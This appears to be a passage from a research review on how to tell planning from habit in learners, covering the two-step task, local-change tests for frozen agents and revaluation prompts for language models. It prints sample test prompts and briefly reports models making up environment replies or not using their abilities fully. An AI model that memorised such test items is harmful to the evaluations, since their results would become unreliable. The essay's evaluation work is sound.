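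To see how the task separates two kinds of learner, suppose that each second stage has only one option and that both stages are currently worth 0.5. The learner picks symbol A, a rare transition takes it to B's usual stage, and it wins 1. With a learning rate of 0.2, the value of that stage rises to 0.5 + 0.2 × (1 − 0.5) = 0.6. A model-based learner then values the symbols at

A: 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

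B: 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

It switches to B, because B is the more reliable way to reach the stage that has just paid out. A simple model-free learner credits the win to the symbol it picked. Its value for A rises from 0.5 to 0.6, its value for B stays at 0.5, and it picks A again. The other three kinds of trial work the same way:

| Last trial | Model-based value of the same symbol and the other one | Model-based learner | Model-free value of the same symbol and the other one | Model-free learner |
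|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | 0.57 and 0.53 | Stays | 0.60 and 0.50 | Stays |
| Rare transition, reward | 0.53 and 0.57 | Switches | 0.60 and 0.50 | Stays |
| Common transition, no reward | 0.43 and 0.47 | Switches | 0.40 and 0.50 | Switches |
| Rare transition, no reward | 0.47 and 0.43 | Stays | 0.40 and 0.50 | Switches |

Real choices are noisy, so researchers calculate a *stay probability*, the share of trials on which the learner repeats its first choice, for each of the four rows. A model-free learner stays more often after any reward. For a model-based learner, the effect of a reward reverses after a rare transition, which statisticians call an interaction between reward and transition. The differences in stay probability can be small. If the odds of choosing A over B are e^(5d), where d is A's value minus B's, the model-based learner in the example stays 55%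 of the time after the first kind of trial and 45% after the second. Researchers therefore need many trials, and Daw and colleagues ran 201 per person.

People showed both patterns. They were more likely to stay after a reward overall, and the interaction was also clear. When the team fitted a weighted mix of the two learners to each person's choices, the median weight on the model-based learner was 39%.

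Daw and colleagues describe the task as an extension of devaluation experiments, since the values of the second stages keep changing and the first choice should change with them. A rare transition is roughly like placing an animal directly in the changed room, because it shows the learner a stage that it would normally reach by the other choice. Unlike in a devaluation experiment, though, the learner makes the first choice and sees what follows on each of hundreds of trials.

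### A network that showed the model-based pattern

Wang and colleagues gave their recurrent network a version of the task with transition probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25. One second stage gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1, and the better stage was chosen at random at the start of each ten-trial episode. The better first choice therefore earned a reward 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 70% of the time, and the worse one 30% of the time. The transition probabilities were the same in every episode, so the network could store them in its weights during training, but it had to learn which second stage was better within each episode.

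With its weights frozen, the network showed the full model-based pattern. When a reward followed a rare transition, it tended to switch its choice. When the team removed the reward from the network's inputs, it performed at chance, which confirms that it was adapting to the rewards it received during the episode.

Although the network was trained with a model-free method, it afterward behaved as researchers expect a planner to behave. But Wang and colleagues suspected that it did not plan, because a model-free learner can produce the same pattern if it represents its situation in the right way.

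### How a learner can produce the pattern without planning

In *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015) built two such learners and simulated them mainly in a simplified task, with transition probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and one option at each second stage. One second stage paid out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these payout rates swapped every 50 trials.

The first learner, *reward-as-cue*, uses the last trial's result as a cue for its next choice. It learns four rules by trial and error, such as "after a reward at A's usual stage, choose A" and "after no reward at A's usual stage, choose B". These rules still work when the good stage changes, so the learner never has to update them. It switches after a reward that followed a rare transition, as a planner would, but it doesn't predict where either choice leads.

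The second, *latent-state*, keeps an estimate of which stage is currently the good one and has a fixed response to each possibility. In the version that Wang and colleagues used, suppose the learner starts an episode with no idea which stage is good and wins at B's usual stage. The probability that this stage is the good one is now

0.9 × 0.5 / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

The learner chooses B, whichever symbol brought it to the reward. This requires only one number in memory and the rule "if B's stage is good, choose B" in its weights. The network had trained on thousands of episodes in which that rule was correct.

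Training for reward alone would not favor a planner over the latent-state learner. In the simplified task, a planner with the best settings won on 64.9% of trials, the latent-state learner did about as well, and a standard model-free learner won on 59.4%. In the original task, the strategies' win rates did not differ significantly.

Akam and colleagues also found that even the standard model-free learner showed the interaction in the simplified task, although it ignores transitions. A common transition followed by a reward occurs 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the time when the learner picks the better symbol, but 0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of the time when it picks the worse one. Most trials of this kind therefore occur when the learner already favors the better symbol and would probably have repeated its choice anyway. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) likewise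 showed that small changes to the task can make purely model-free learners produce the interaction.

The false interaction in the simplified task disappeared when the analysis accounted for whether the first choice on the previous trial was the better one. This artifact probably does not explain the network's behavior, because the standard model-free learner also repeats its first choice more often after any reward, while the network showed a purely model-based pattern. The latent-state strategy remains a plausible explanation.

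### Remedies, and how well they suit networks

Researchers can detect reward-as-cue by testing whether trials before the last one affect the agent's choice. Under reward-as-cue, only the last trial matters, while a planner's choice also reflects earlier trials, with gradually decreasing weight. This check does not catch the latent-state learner. Akam and colleagues distinguished it from a planner by fitting both models to the choices and comparing the fits, but the differences were small even with ten simulated sessions of 10,000 trials each. They doubted that the comparison would always work with animals or people, who complete far fewer trials and may mix strategies. A frozen network can easily complete 100,000 trials, so the comparison suits frozen networks better than rats.

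They also suggested limiting practice so that subjects do not learn the shortcut, but this helps little with a network that acquired its ability through long training. Another of their suggestions was to look at neural data, which is easier to collect from an artificial network because researchers can record all its activations.

In *When Does Model-Based Control Pay Off?*, Kool, Cushman and Gershman (2016) redesigned the task so that each trial begins at one of two starting points that lead to the same second stages. A simple model-free learner that wins after one start learns nothing about its choice at the other, while a planner can use the information at both. This is closer to a revaluation test, but a latent-state learner can still pass by using one rule for each start.

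The strongest behavioral remedy Akam and colleagues proposed is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A leads mostly to the stage B used to lead to, and vice versa. The rule "if this stage is good, choose B" then stops being reliable. *The Anterior Cingulate Cortex Predicts Future States to Mediate Model-Based Action Selection* describes a task that includes such reversals to prevent habits that look like planning.

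A reversal that confuses a rat after a few thousand trials may be routine for a deep agent, which can train on many more. In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022), an agent trained on a task with reversals for 16,000 episodes of 100 trials, or 1.6 million trials, and an extra input indicated which transitions currently applied. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* describes the same kind of cued task. With two possible sets of transitions and two possible good stages, an agent needs only four rules. The task is harder without the cue because the agent must infer the transitions as well as the good stage, but there are still only four situations.

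An experimenter could instead introduce the first reversal after freezing the weights. A network that kept using its old rule would then choose the worse symbol and win 30% of the time instead of 70%. But a network that planned with transition probabilities stored in its weights would make the same mistake. A failure is therefore informative only if the network has practiced learning new transitions during an episode.

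### When the subject has the wrong model

Conversely, a planner can look partly model-free if it misunderstands the task. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, simulated purely model-based learners with wrong beliefs. One believed that choosing a certain first symbol halved the value of whatever followed. Another used a learning rate of 0.8 after common transitions and 0.2 after rare ones.

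The second learner shows how the error arises. If both stages are worth 0.5, a reward after a common transition raises the visited stage to 0.9. The learner then values the symbol it just chose at 0.78 and the other at 0.62, so it strongly prefers to stay. A reward after a rare transition raises the visited stage only to 0.6. The chosen symbol is then worth 0.53 and the other 0.57, as in the earlier example, so the learner only slightly prefers to switch. Averaged over both kinds of transition, a reward makes the learner more likely to stay, which counts as a sign of model-free learning in the standard analysis. Both misinformed planners were classified as mixtures of model-based and model-free learners in the same analysis.

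Feher da Silva and Hare then gave people a story that explained the rare transitions. The story involved magic carpets for 21 participants and spaceships for another 24. The probabilities were the same as in the original task. The median weight on model-based learning was 0.76 with the carpets and 0.79 with the spaceships. It was 0.39 in the original experiment and 0.27 among 206 people who had done an abstract version for Kool and colleagues.

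*Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, an essay with almost the same title as that early report, explains that the researchers had set out to study habits. Their first participants reacted to rewards in ways that neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain, so the researchers suspected confusion and rewrote the instructions. *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), their published paper, concludes that someone who plans with a wrong model can easily look like a mixed learner. Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2020), in *Explicit knowledge of task structure is the primary determinant*, also found that people's model-based choices depend mainly on explicit knowledge of the task.

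Clear instructions may not remove every simple effect of reward. *Automatic value learning results in counterproductive human behavior* reanalyzed data from a later story-based experiment by Feher da Silva and colleagues. The instructions explained that an option's position on the screen did not matter, but people were still more likely to choose the same position again after a reward. They may have been planning which symbol to choose while also favoring recently rewarded positions, so this finding does not contradict the higher model-based weights.

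A frozen agent usually gets no instructions, and its expectations about a task come from training. If rewards never changed during its training episodes, it might reasonably treat a single surprising reward as noise. An experimenter might then conclude that the agent cannot plan, when it has only learned that its environment is stable.

### A local-change test for a frozen agent

Learners in the two-step task keep making the choice that the experimenter wants to test, which leaves a gap that a local-change test could fill. The design proposed below applies the logic of the LoCA setup to an agent that learns through memory.

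The agent lives in a corridor with six doors, each leading to one of six rooms with different amounts of food. In every training episode, the experimenter shuffles the connections between doors and rooms as well as the amounts of food. Six doors and six rooms allow 720 sets of connections, and the experimenter keeps some of them for the test. The agent receives its last action and reward as inputs. During training, the food sometimes changes in the middle of an episode, and the experimenter sometimes moves the agent to a random place, so neither event is strange in itself. But the agent always discovers changes in food by walking through a door. After training, the experimenter does the following:

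1. Freeze the weights and start an episode with connections that the agent has never seen.
2. Let the agent explore until it reliably chooses the door to the best room.
3. Put the agent directly into one of the poorer rooms, which now has more food than any other, and repeat this several times. Do not clear its memory.
4. Save a copy of its memory, return it to the corridor and record the first door it chooses. End the run before it sees what is behind the door.
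5. Restore the saved memory and repeat step 4 from other positions in the corridor.

Restoring the memory gives every run the same starting point, so the agent cannot carry what it learns in one test run into the next. Experimenters cannot do this with rats. An agent that sticks to its old choice will never pick the right door, and one that chooses at random will pick it one time in six.

A few controls make the result easier to interpret. If the experimenter clears the memory before step 4, the agent should do no better than chance. If the food in the poorer room has not changed, the agent should keep choosing its old door. Without this second control, an agent that just returns to the last room it was in would pass. The experimenter should also run the reverse test, making the food in the best room bad and checking that the agent chooses the second-best room.

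If the agent fails, it may have forgotten the new amount of food. The networks that Wang and colleagues trained output a value estimate with each action, so the experimenter can put the agent back in the changed room and see whether the estimate rises before the agent reaches the food. The agent may also have forgotten which door leads to that room. To check this, the experimenter can train it on a second task in which it must go to whichever room a signal indicates.

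The test has to fit within the agent's memory. Wang and colleagues cleared their networks' memory at the start of every episode, so an agent like theirs has to complete all five steps in one episode, no longer than those it trained on. An agent that remembers past episodes could take the test over several. *Been There, Done That* (2018) describes such an agent and a version of the two-step task for it. A barcode appears at the second stage, and when the same barcode returns in a later episode, the agent can retrieve what happened the first time. It could use that memory simply to repeat or avoid its earlier action, or combine it with what it knows about the transitions.

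Existing navigation experiments come close to the proposed test, but they let the agent walk to the goal before testing whether it can plan a route there. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a three-dimensional maze whose layout stayed the same while the goal moved to a different place in each episode. The agent took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later trips, but by then it had already experienced at least one route. An experimenter could turn this into a local-change test by placing the agent beside the goal and then moving the agent away. The layout would also have to vary, because the goal could be in only four places and the network could have learned a set of routes to each of them in training. Wang and colleagues cite earlier work by Ilin, Kozma and Werbos in which recurrent networks trained on random mazes came to approximate dynamic programming,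 the family of planning methods that includes value iteration.

A transformer's input includes a record of both the old and the new amount of food, much as a large replay buffer holds outdated rewards, so the agent has to give the later entry priority. If it fails, the experimenter can test whether old entries were the cause by shortening the early part of the record or adding visits to the changed room. A language model's prompt can serve as the same kind of record.

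How the developers trained the transformer affects what a failure means. Suppose they trained it to continue records of a Q-learning agent that was gradually improving at new tasks. A perfect copy would reproduce that agent's mistakes as well as its progress, so after visiting the changed room it would go back to the old door. If the same network passed the test after being trained on a planner's records instead, the developers would know that the first failure came from the Q-learning records and not from a limit of the network.

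## Testing language models

A language model is a network trained to predict the next *token* in a text, usually a word or part of one. Its weights are normally frozen during use, so an experimenter puts the original task, the change and the final question into the prompt. The test takes minutes to run, but the result can be hard to interpret because the model has all this information available when it answers, may have trained on similar puzzles, and can write out a plan first.

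### A revaluation test in a prompt

The following prompt tests reward revaluation:

> A hall has a red door and a blue door. The red door leads to the library, which leads to the cellar, where a box holds 10 coins. The blue door leads to the kitchen, which leads to the attic, where a box holds 50 coins. Later, you wake up in the library, walk to the cellar and find 100 coins in the box. Then you wake up in the kitchen, walk to the attic and find 50 coins. You are now back in the hall and can take only one route. Which door do you choose to get the most coins?

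The correct answer is the red door. Without the two sentences about waking up, the correct answer is the blue door. The experimenter should ask this shorter version first to check that the model can do the original task. The two sentences never mention the doors, so the model has to connect the cellar's new amount to the red door through the library.

Small edits produce other versions:

| What the model reads about the later visits | Correct door |
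|---|---|
| The cellar now holds 100 coins, and the attic still holds 50 | Red |
| The library now leads to the attic and the kitchen to the cellar; the amounts are the same | Red |
| The cellar now holds 30 coins, and the attic still holds 50 | Blue |

The version with 30 coins is a control for models that switch doors whenever a story mentions a change. Such a model passes the other two versions but fails this one. The experimenter should also swap the colors and the order of the routes, so that a model can't pass by favoring a word or the route it read about last. Using more than two doors also helps, because a model that guesses between two is right half the time.

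### CogEval and the models of 2023

The prompt above is a variation on one from CogEval, a protocol for testing cognitive abilities in language models. *Evaluating Cognitive Maps and Planning in Large Language Models with CogEval* (Momennejad, Hasanbeig and colleagues, 2023) turned the two-sequence test for people and several related experiments into text. It described six graphs, or sets of places joined by one-step connections. These were a small line, a small tree, a deeper line with random transitions, and three larger graphs made of clusters. The places could be numbered rooms, rooms in no particular order, or people with social ties.

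The paper lists eight models, and its results also include a ninth, Pythia-20B. These are the average scores of four of them, where 1 means that every answer was correct:

| Task | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Claude 1 | LLaMA-13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best route, nothing changed | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Reward revaluation | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0.28 |
| Transition revaluation | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
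| Policy revaluation | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.04 |

GPT-4 scores highest on reward revaluation, lower on transition revaluation and lowest on policy revaluation, the order expected of a learner with a successor representation. But it found the best route only 58% of the time when nothing had changed, so its result would be inconclusive under the 2022 LoCA rules. Each score may also average over a different mix of problems, because the number of answers for each combination of task, graph, items, model and settings ranged from 1 to 30.

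The clearest failures came from the clustered graphs. GPT-4 could list which places were connected, but it rarely found the shortest path to a place one cluster away. It failed all 30 attempts at the least random setting and succeeded at most 10% of the time at the other two. Models invented connections, took detours or went in loops. Instructions to search the graph systematically helped with some tasks, but hardly at all with paths to another cluster.

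Momennejad and colleagues concluded that the models had no planning ability "out of the box". They explained that the models scored better on small graphs because those prompts already state every route, so after a change the model only has to edit one step. The coin prompt has the same weakness. An experimenter can avoid it by listing the connections one at a time in random order, so that no sentence contains a whole route.

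The team tried to avoid puzzles that the models had seen in training. The original experiments used pictures or videos, and GPT-4 could not describe one of the experiments or draw its map when the team pointed it to a figure in the published paper. This precaution is no longer enough, because the prompts have been online since 2023 and newer models may have trained on them. An experimenter should generate new graphs, names and amounts for every run. A model could still recognize the type of puzzle, so the control with 30 coins remains necessary.

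Wording and content also affected the scores. In a regression by Momennejad and colleagues, performance depended strongly on the graph, the model, the task and the kind of items, while the randomness setting made no significant difference. An extra prompt to reason step by step raised GPT-4's score on one shortcut task from 0.56 to 1.00, but the score of davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, fell from 0.49 to 0.09 with the same addition. An experimenter who tried only one wording could have judged either model a good planner or a very poor one. The remedy is to write many versions with the same facts, choose special instructions on separate practice graphs, and report how much the score varies between versions.

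Even GPT-4's failures did not all come from its weights. Mondal, Webb and Momennejad (2023), in *Improving Planning with Large Language Models*, put GPT-4 inside a program that calls it many times:

1. One call proposes several moves.
2. Another checks whether each move is allowed and sends back corrections.
3. A third predicts where each allowed move leads.
4. The program repeats these steps to look further ahead, and a fourth call estimates how many steps remain to the goal from each place it reaches.
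5. The program takes the move that leads toward the best of these places.

This system solved every problem in the unchanged task and never used a connection that did not exist. On reward revaluation, it did better than GPT-4 answering directly, but about as well as GPT-4 with a few worked examples in its prompt. So worked examples alone may be enough for reward revaluation, while harder problems benefit from the search.

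### Newer models and written reasoning

The CogEval scores come from models released in 2023 or earlier, so they do not show what current models can do. Since then, developers have trained *reasoning models*, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. A reasoning model can trace both routes in the coin prompt in a few lines, so it would probably solve that version easily.

Evidence from related tasks also suggests that the 2023 scores are out of date. In *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (2025), the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came close to human performance at exploring combinations of elements, although OpenAI's o1 did better. DeepSeek-R1 repeated known combinations less often than ordinary language models did, but it made more failed attempts at new combinations than people or o1 did. A model that explores well is more likely to discover a change,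 but the task does not test whether the model would then account for that change elsewhere.

In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models*, Qin, Cohen and Reddy (2026) tested eleven open-weight models with about 600 million to 70 billion parameters. Each prompt stated two relationships between three people or things, such as who is whose daughter, and asked about a relationship that followed from them. Models with more than about ten billion parameters usually answered correctly, including when random three-letter strings replaced familiar names. The team read the answers from next-token probabilities, so the models could not write anything before answering.

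Linking two facts this way is the same kind of step as connecting the cellar to the red door. But no facts changed in these prompts, so a model never had to override an old one. To turn the task into a revaluation test, the experimenter could say that Ann's daughter is Bea and Bea's daughter is Cleo, then correct the second fact to say that Bea's daughter is Dora, and ask who Ann's granddaughter is.

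Written reasoning complicates the interpretation of a pass. If the model writes "the red door leads to the library, the library leads to the cellar, and the cellar now has 100 coins", it has planned in the open. Its choice still counts as model-based behavior, but the network may have had to make only one small step at a time. The experimenter should therefore run the same problems under three conditions:

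- The model may write as much as it likes before answering.
- The model must answer at once, and the experimenter compares the probabilities of "red" and "blue" as the next token. Asking a commercial model for a short answer is not enough if it still reasons out of view.
- The model continues from a piece of reasoning in which the experimenter has changed one amount. If its answer follows the altered amount and not the prompt, the written text is determining the choice.

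A model that passes only when it can write out its reasoning before answering needs that text to plan. A model that also passes when it answers immediately either combines the facts internally or uses a shortcut that the other controls missed.

Another problem is that the prompt states the change outright. Even a story about waking up in the library is a short summary with little besides the facts the model needs. Momennejad and colleagues acknowledged that people in the original experiments learned the structure gradually, one state at a time, whereas their own prompts described it in words. To find out whether this matters, an experimenter can build the house as a text game. The model moves by typing commands, and the game describes one room at a time, including irrelevant changes such as new wallpaper. The experimenter compares its choices with those of a model that reads a plain statement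 of the same facts. If only the model given the plain statement chooses correctly, the one playing the game may have overlooked the change or lost track of it among the other details.

In such a game, the software must stop the model after every command and insert the real result. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models in a text environment in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* and found that the models often made up the environment's replies. A model that invents the contents of the cellar has not experienced the change.

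### Exploration without rewards

When the change is in the prompt, the model only has to use information it can still read. Tolman's rats had learned the maze long before they had a reason to use it. The closest equivalent for a language model is information stored in its weights during training.

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, claim to have found latent learning in language models. They trained models in two stages. In the first, a model wrote several answers to each question, and training made all of them more likely without checking whether they were correct, with a penalty for moving too far from a reference model. In the second, ordinary reinforcement learning favored answers that received more reward than the other answers to the same question. The tasks were mathematics problems and operating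 computers and phones from images of the screen.

These are the average scores on six mathematics benchmarks, in percent:

| Model | Before training | After the unrewarded stage | Rewards throughout | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
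| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Training in two stages beat training with rewards throughout by 0.4 to 3.1 points, but the advantage is fragile. For Qwen 1.5B, which gained the most, about 2.5 of the 3.1 points came from solving five more of the 70 problems in two competition sets. The team also reported each model's best average, which favors whichever method gets more chances to produce a high score.

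On the screen tasks, the unrewarded stage helped the smaller of two models much more than the larger one, which got worse on some benchmarks. On one phone benchmark, the smaller model's accuracy in choosing the right type of action rose by 29 points, compared with 2 points for the larger model.

The models may also have trained for different lengths of time. In mathematics, the team used the same settings, including 500 steps, for both kinds of training. If each stage lasted 500 steps, the two-stage models trained twice as long and should be compared with models that trained on rewards for 1,000 steps. Tolman's design did not have this problem, because the rats that found food late had run the maze just as often as the rats that always found it.

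The team's mathematical explanation is inconclusive. It proves that unrewarded training cannot make a model worse if the model already tends to choose better tokens than a reference model does. But if the reference is the model before training, the two start out identical, and the theorem predicts no improvement.

The design resembles Tolman's maze experiment, but in the mathematics tests the models saw only questions and their own unchecked answers, not an environment, and the goal of solving such problems never changed. The models also ended up only slightly better after many steps of training on rewards, whereas the rats needed only one meal to improve. The results may show that the method is a useful warm-up for reinforcement learning, but they don't show that the models stored facts about an environment and later used them for a new goal.

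### Information in the weights and in the prompt

Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues came closer to Tolman's question in *Latent learning* (2025). They trained transformers from scratch to control which facts appeared in training and how the networks used them. In one experiment, they trained a network on codebooks that assigned an output symbol to each of 40 input symbols, and on examples of messages encoded with them. For certain codebooks, they left some symbols out of the encoding examples. They then tested the network on encoding messages made only of those symbols.

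The network could recite the codebook, and it could encode the messages if the codebook was in its prompt, but otherwise it almost always failed to encode them. Similarly, after learning a relationship in one direction, the network could usually reverse it if the original sentence was in the prompt, but not from its weights alone.

Another experiment used mazes with 20 objects each. The agent practiced finding 15 of the objects and only passed the other five on its way. It later had to find those five. Agents learned either by reinforcement learning from images or by imitating the best routes in text. In both cases, they did much worse on the five objects than on the 15, although they had seen all of them many times. Some of their successes probably came from wandering until they found the object, so a test of planning should measure the first moves or the length of the route.

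To remedy this, the team added at least one relevant training episode to the network's input, in most experiments along with some irrelevant ones. This nearly solved the codebook and reversal tests and helped in the mazes, though performance there stayed far below that on familiar goals. Irrelevant episodes alone helped little. Without practice at using information within a single prompt, the network got only about 12% of the reversals and 6% of the codebook tests right, even with the relevant episodes.

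Lampinen and colleagues chose the relevant episodes themselves, so their experiments do not show that an agent could find them on its own. They also cite studies in which language models did combine facts from separate training documents, though usually with low accuracy. In their own tests, networks did fairly well at reversals when similar things had similar properties, because they could guess the answer by association.

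A revaluation test can therefore give opposite results for the same model, depending on whether the information is in its weights or its prompt. To test the weights, an experimenter could train a model on documents that describe the house with the red and blue doors, then on a document that mentions only the cellar's new amount, and then ask which door to take without showing the model any of the documents. The experimenter should also ask how many coins are in the cellar and where each door leads. If the model answers those questions correctly but picks the door that was better before the change, it has stored the facts without combining them. The experimenter can then put the documents in the prompt to see whether the model can combine the facts there.

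### Having an ability and using it

A model can also fail because it does not make full use of what it can do. Everitt and colleagues call the tendency to use available abilities toward a given goal *goal-directedness*. Unlike the psychologists' term, this measure compares a model's score with the score its abilities would allow:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its abilities − random score)

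In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, and it could take any number of noisy measurements of each block. The team first tested how accurately the model could estimate a single block's height when that was its only task. It then simulated a builder that made errors of the same size and always picked the two blocks with the highest estimates. With four blocks between 5 and 10 cm tall, two random blocks reach 15 cm on average and the best two reach 17 cm. If a model can measure almost perfectly, the simulated builder averages about 17 cm, so a model whose own towers average 16 cm has a goal-directedness of (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5.

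The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most scored below 1 on some tasks, especially those that required gathering information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task, and the longer text did not explain the drop in performance. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then started building without taking them. Models did somewhat better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that their answer didn't matter.

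The same comparison can help explain a failed revaluation test. Suppose a model reports the new amounts and traces both routes correctly on 90% of separate questions. If it guesses in the remaining cases, it should pick the right door 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of the time. If it picks the right door 65% of the time, the measure is (0.65 − 0.5) / (0.95 − 0.5), or about 0.33.

That low value may reflect a lack of ability rather than an unwillingness to try. Everitt and colleagues assume that a model understands how the parts of a task fit together, because otherwise a poor score may reflect a lack of planning ability. But a revaluation test measures whether the model can fit the parts together. An experimenter can separate the two explanations by repeating the test with a prompt that encourages effort but adds no facts or search instructions. If the model then picks the right door, it was already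 able to combine the facts. If it still fails, the experimenter can supply the two completed routes with their new amounts and ask only which is better. If the model succeeds, it can choose the better outcome, so it probably had trouble working out where the doors lead.

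## What a pass or a failure shows about hidden planning

A language model that picks the red door without writing anything first may have traced the route internally. So may a recurrent network that goes straight to the door of a newly stocked room. Nobody built a planning component into either of them, so any planning they do is hidden in their weights and activations. An experimenter who infers it from their choices alone relies on three premises:

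1. The agent changed its choices as soon as it had learned about the change.
2. It had not revisited the places where it made those choices.
3. Only an agent that plans with a world model could do this.

If all three are true, the agent plans. Careful test design can help a great deal in establishing the first two. The third, that only planning could produce the result, is much harder to defend, although Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues state it outright. They write that near-optimal choices everywhere after a local change, even in places the agent has not recently visited, are "impossible to achieve without an internal world model".

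### Five places in a line

A line of five places is small enough to check this claim by hand:

T1 – z – x – y – T2

Reaching T1 or T2 ends the episode. Place z is inside the T1-zone, and any step from it leads to T1. From x and y, the agent can step left or right. T2 always gives a reward of 2, while T1 gives 4 at first and 1 later. The discount factor is 0.9.

Before the change, going left is worth 0.9 × 4 = 3.6 at x and 0.9 × 3.6 = 3.24 at y. Stepping right from y earns only 2, so the agent goes left everywhere. The experimenter then lowers T1's reward to 1 and keeps starting the agent at z until its value for z has fallen to 1. Four learners that all mastered the original task now have these values:

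| Learner | Left and right at x | Left and right at y | Choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning without replay | 3.60 and 2.92 | 3.24 and 2.00 | Left at both |
| Successor representation (SR) under the old policy | 0.90 and 0.73 | 0.81 and 2.00 | Left at x, right at y |
| Q-learning with replay | 0.90 and 1.80 | 1.62 and 2.00 | Right at both |
| Full planner | 0.90 and 1.80 | 1.62 and 2.00 | Right at both |

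The SR learner values each first step as if it will go left from then on. At y, left is worth 0.81 and right is worth 2, so it goes right. At x, it values a step right as a move to y followed by a move back, which is worth only 0.9 × 0.81 = 0.729, so it goes left. An experimenter who tested it only at y would wrongly pass it.

Q-learning with replay ends up with exactly the planner's values. Replaying the old step from x to z lowers the value of going left at x to 0.9. The other values take longer to correct, because the value of going right at x still depends on the old value of y, which depends on the value of x. Suppose each replayed step fully corrects its entry, and the agent replays x to z, y to x and x to y in that order. The value of going left at y falls to 2.62 in the first round, 2.13 in the second and 1.72 in the third. After three rounds, going right has the higher value at both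 x and y.

This works only if the buffer no longer holds T1's old reward of 4, as with the local forgetting buffer. The agent then passes even though it has not been back to x or y and has not learned to predict where its actions lead.

### What "at once" and "not revisited" leave open

An agent that changes its choices "at once" does so without new experience at x and y, but it may still have done a great deal of computing. In the published tests, some agents trained inside the T1-zone for millions of steps, which gave them plenty of time to update their values for everywhere else. A pass therefore does not show whether an agent worked out its new choice at x when it got there or long before.

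This difference matters for safety because an agent that plans when it acts can redirect itself after release, as soon as it observes something new, while an agent that revises its values in the background can do so only while training continues.

The experimenter can keep the agent away from x and y, but training can still change its values there through replay or generalization. A neural network uses the same weights for many places, so lowering the value of going left at z may also lower it at x and y. Suppose half of the drop at z, 1.5 out of 3, carries over to going left in both places. The value of going left at x falls from 3.6 to 2.1, below the 2.92 for going right. At y it falls from 3.24 to 1.74, below the 2 for going right. The learner now goes right in both places, without replay or a world model.

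Repeating phase 2 without the change would not distinguish this learner from a planner, because there would be no drop to carry over. A better control is a second run in which the reward at T2 is only 0.5 throughout. T1 is still the better goal after its reward falls to 1, so a planner keeps going left. The generalizing learner steps right at x, where it values left at 2.1 and right at 2.92, and steps left at y, where it values left at 1.74 and right at 0.5, so it moves back and forth and never reaches a goal.

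### Does a replay buffer count as a world model?

A defender of the third premise could reply that the replaying learner's buffer is a world model. In the five-place line, the buffer can hold a record of every possible step, so looking up "left from x" gives the same answer as a perfect model would.

*The LoCA Regret* acknowledges that very different internal processes may produce similar behavior, and cites a 2015 paper by Harm van Seijen and Richard Sutton on planning as learning from replay. Hado van Hasselt and colleagues argued in 2019 that replay, like planning, has the important ability to improve an agent's choices through more computation on the same data.

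There are also good reasons to distinguish replay from a learned model. A replay buffer contains only steps the agent has taken, so if the agent has never stepped right from x, replay cannot evaluate that step, whereas a learned model might predict its outcome from similar steps elsewhere. A buffer of images also doesn't indicate which images show the same place. The old step from x to z and the new step from z to T1 come from different episodes, and the agent can combine them only if its value network treats both images of z as the same place.

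The answer depends partly on how broadly one uses the term "world model". *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that even a policy can be seen as implicitly containing a world model. If buffers and policies count, the third premise is hard to refute but uninformative, because standard model-free agents with replay then have world models too. If a world model must be a learned predictor of the outcomes of actions, the five-place line refutes the premise.

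Developers can release a network without its replay buffer. If they freeze a replay-based learner after it has adapted to one change, it keeps its new choices but can't adjust them to the next change.

Having a component that its designers call a model also doesn't establish whether an agent plans. One NeurIPS reviewer of *The LoCA Regret* pointed out that an agent whose model learns only from rewards may just be using it as a complicated way to compute values.

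### Passing without replay or search

Freezing the weights before the change rules out replay, but an agent can still pass without searching through possible futures.

**Separate values for each type of reward.** *Reward Bases* describes a learner that keeps one value function for each type of reward, such as food or water. It trains each of them by ordinary temporal-difference learning and adds them up, weighted by its current needs m:

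V(s) = m₁V₁(s) + m₂V₂(s) + …

When a need changes, all the values change immediately. The paper uses this to explain an experiment in which rats learned that one lever went with sugar juice and another with extremely salty water. Researchers then put the rats into a new state that mimicked salt deprivation. The rats went to the salt lever immediately, before tasting salt in that state.

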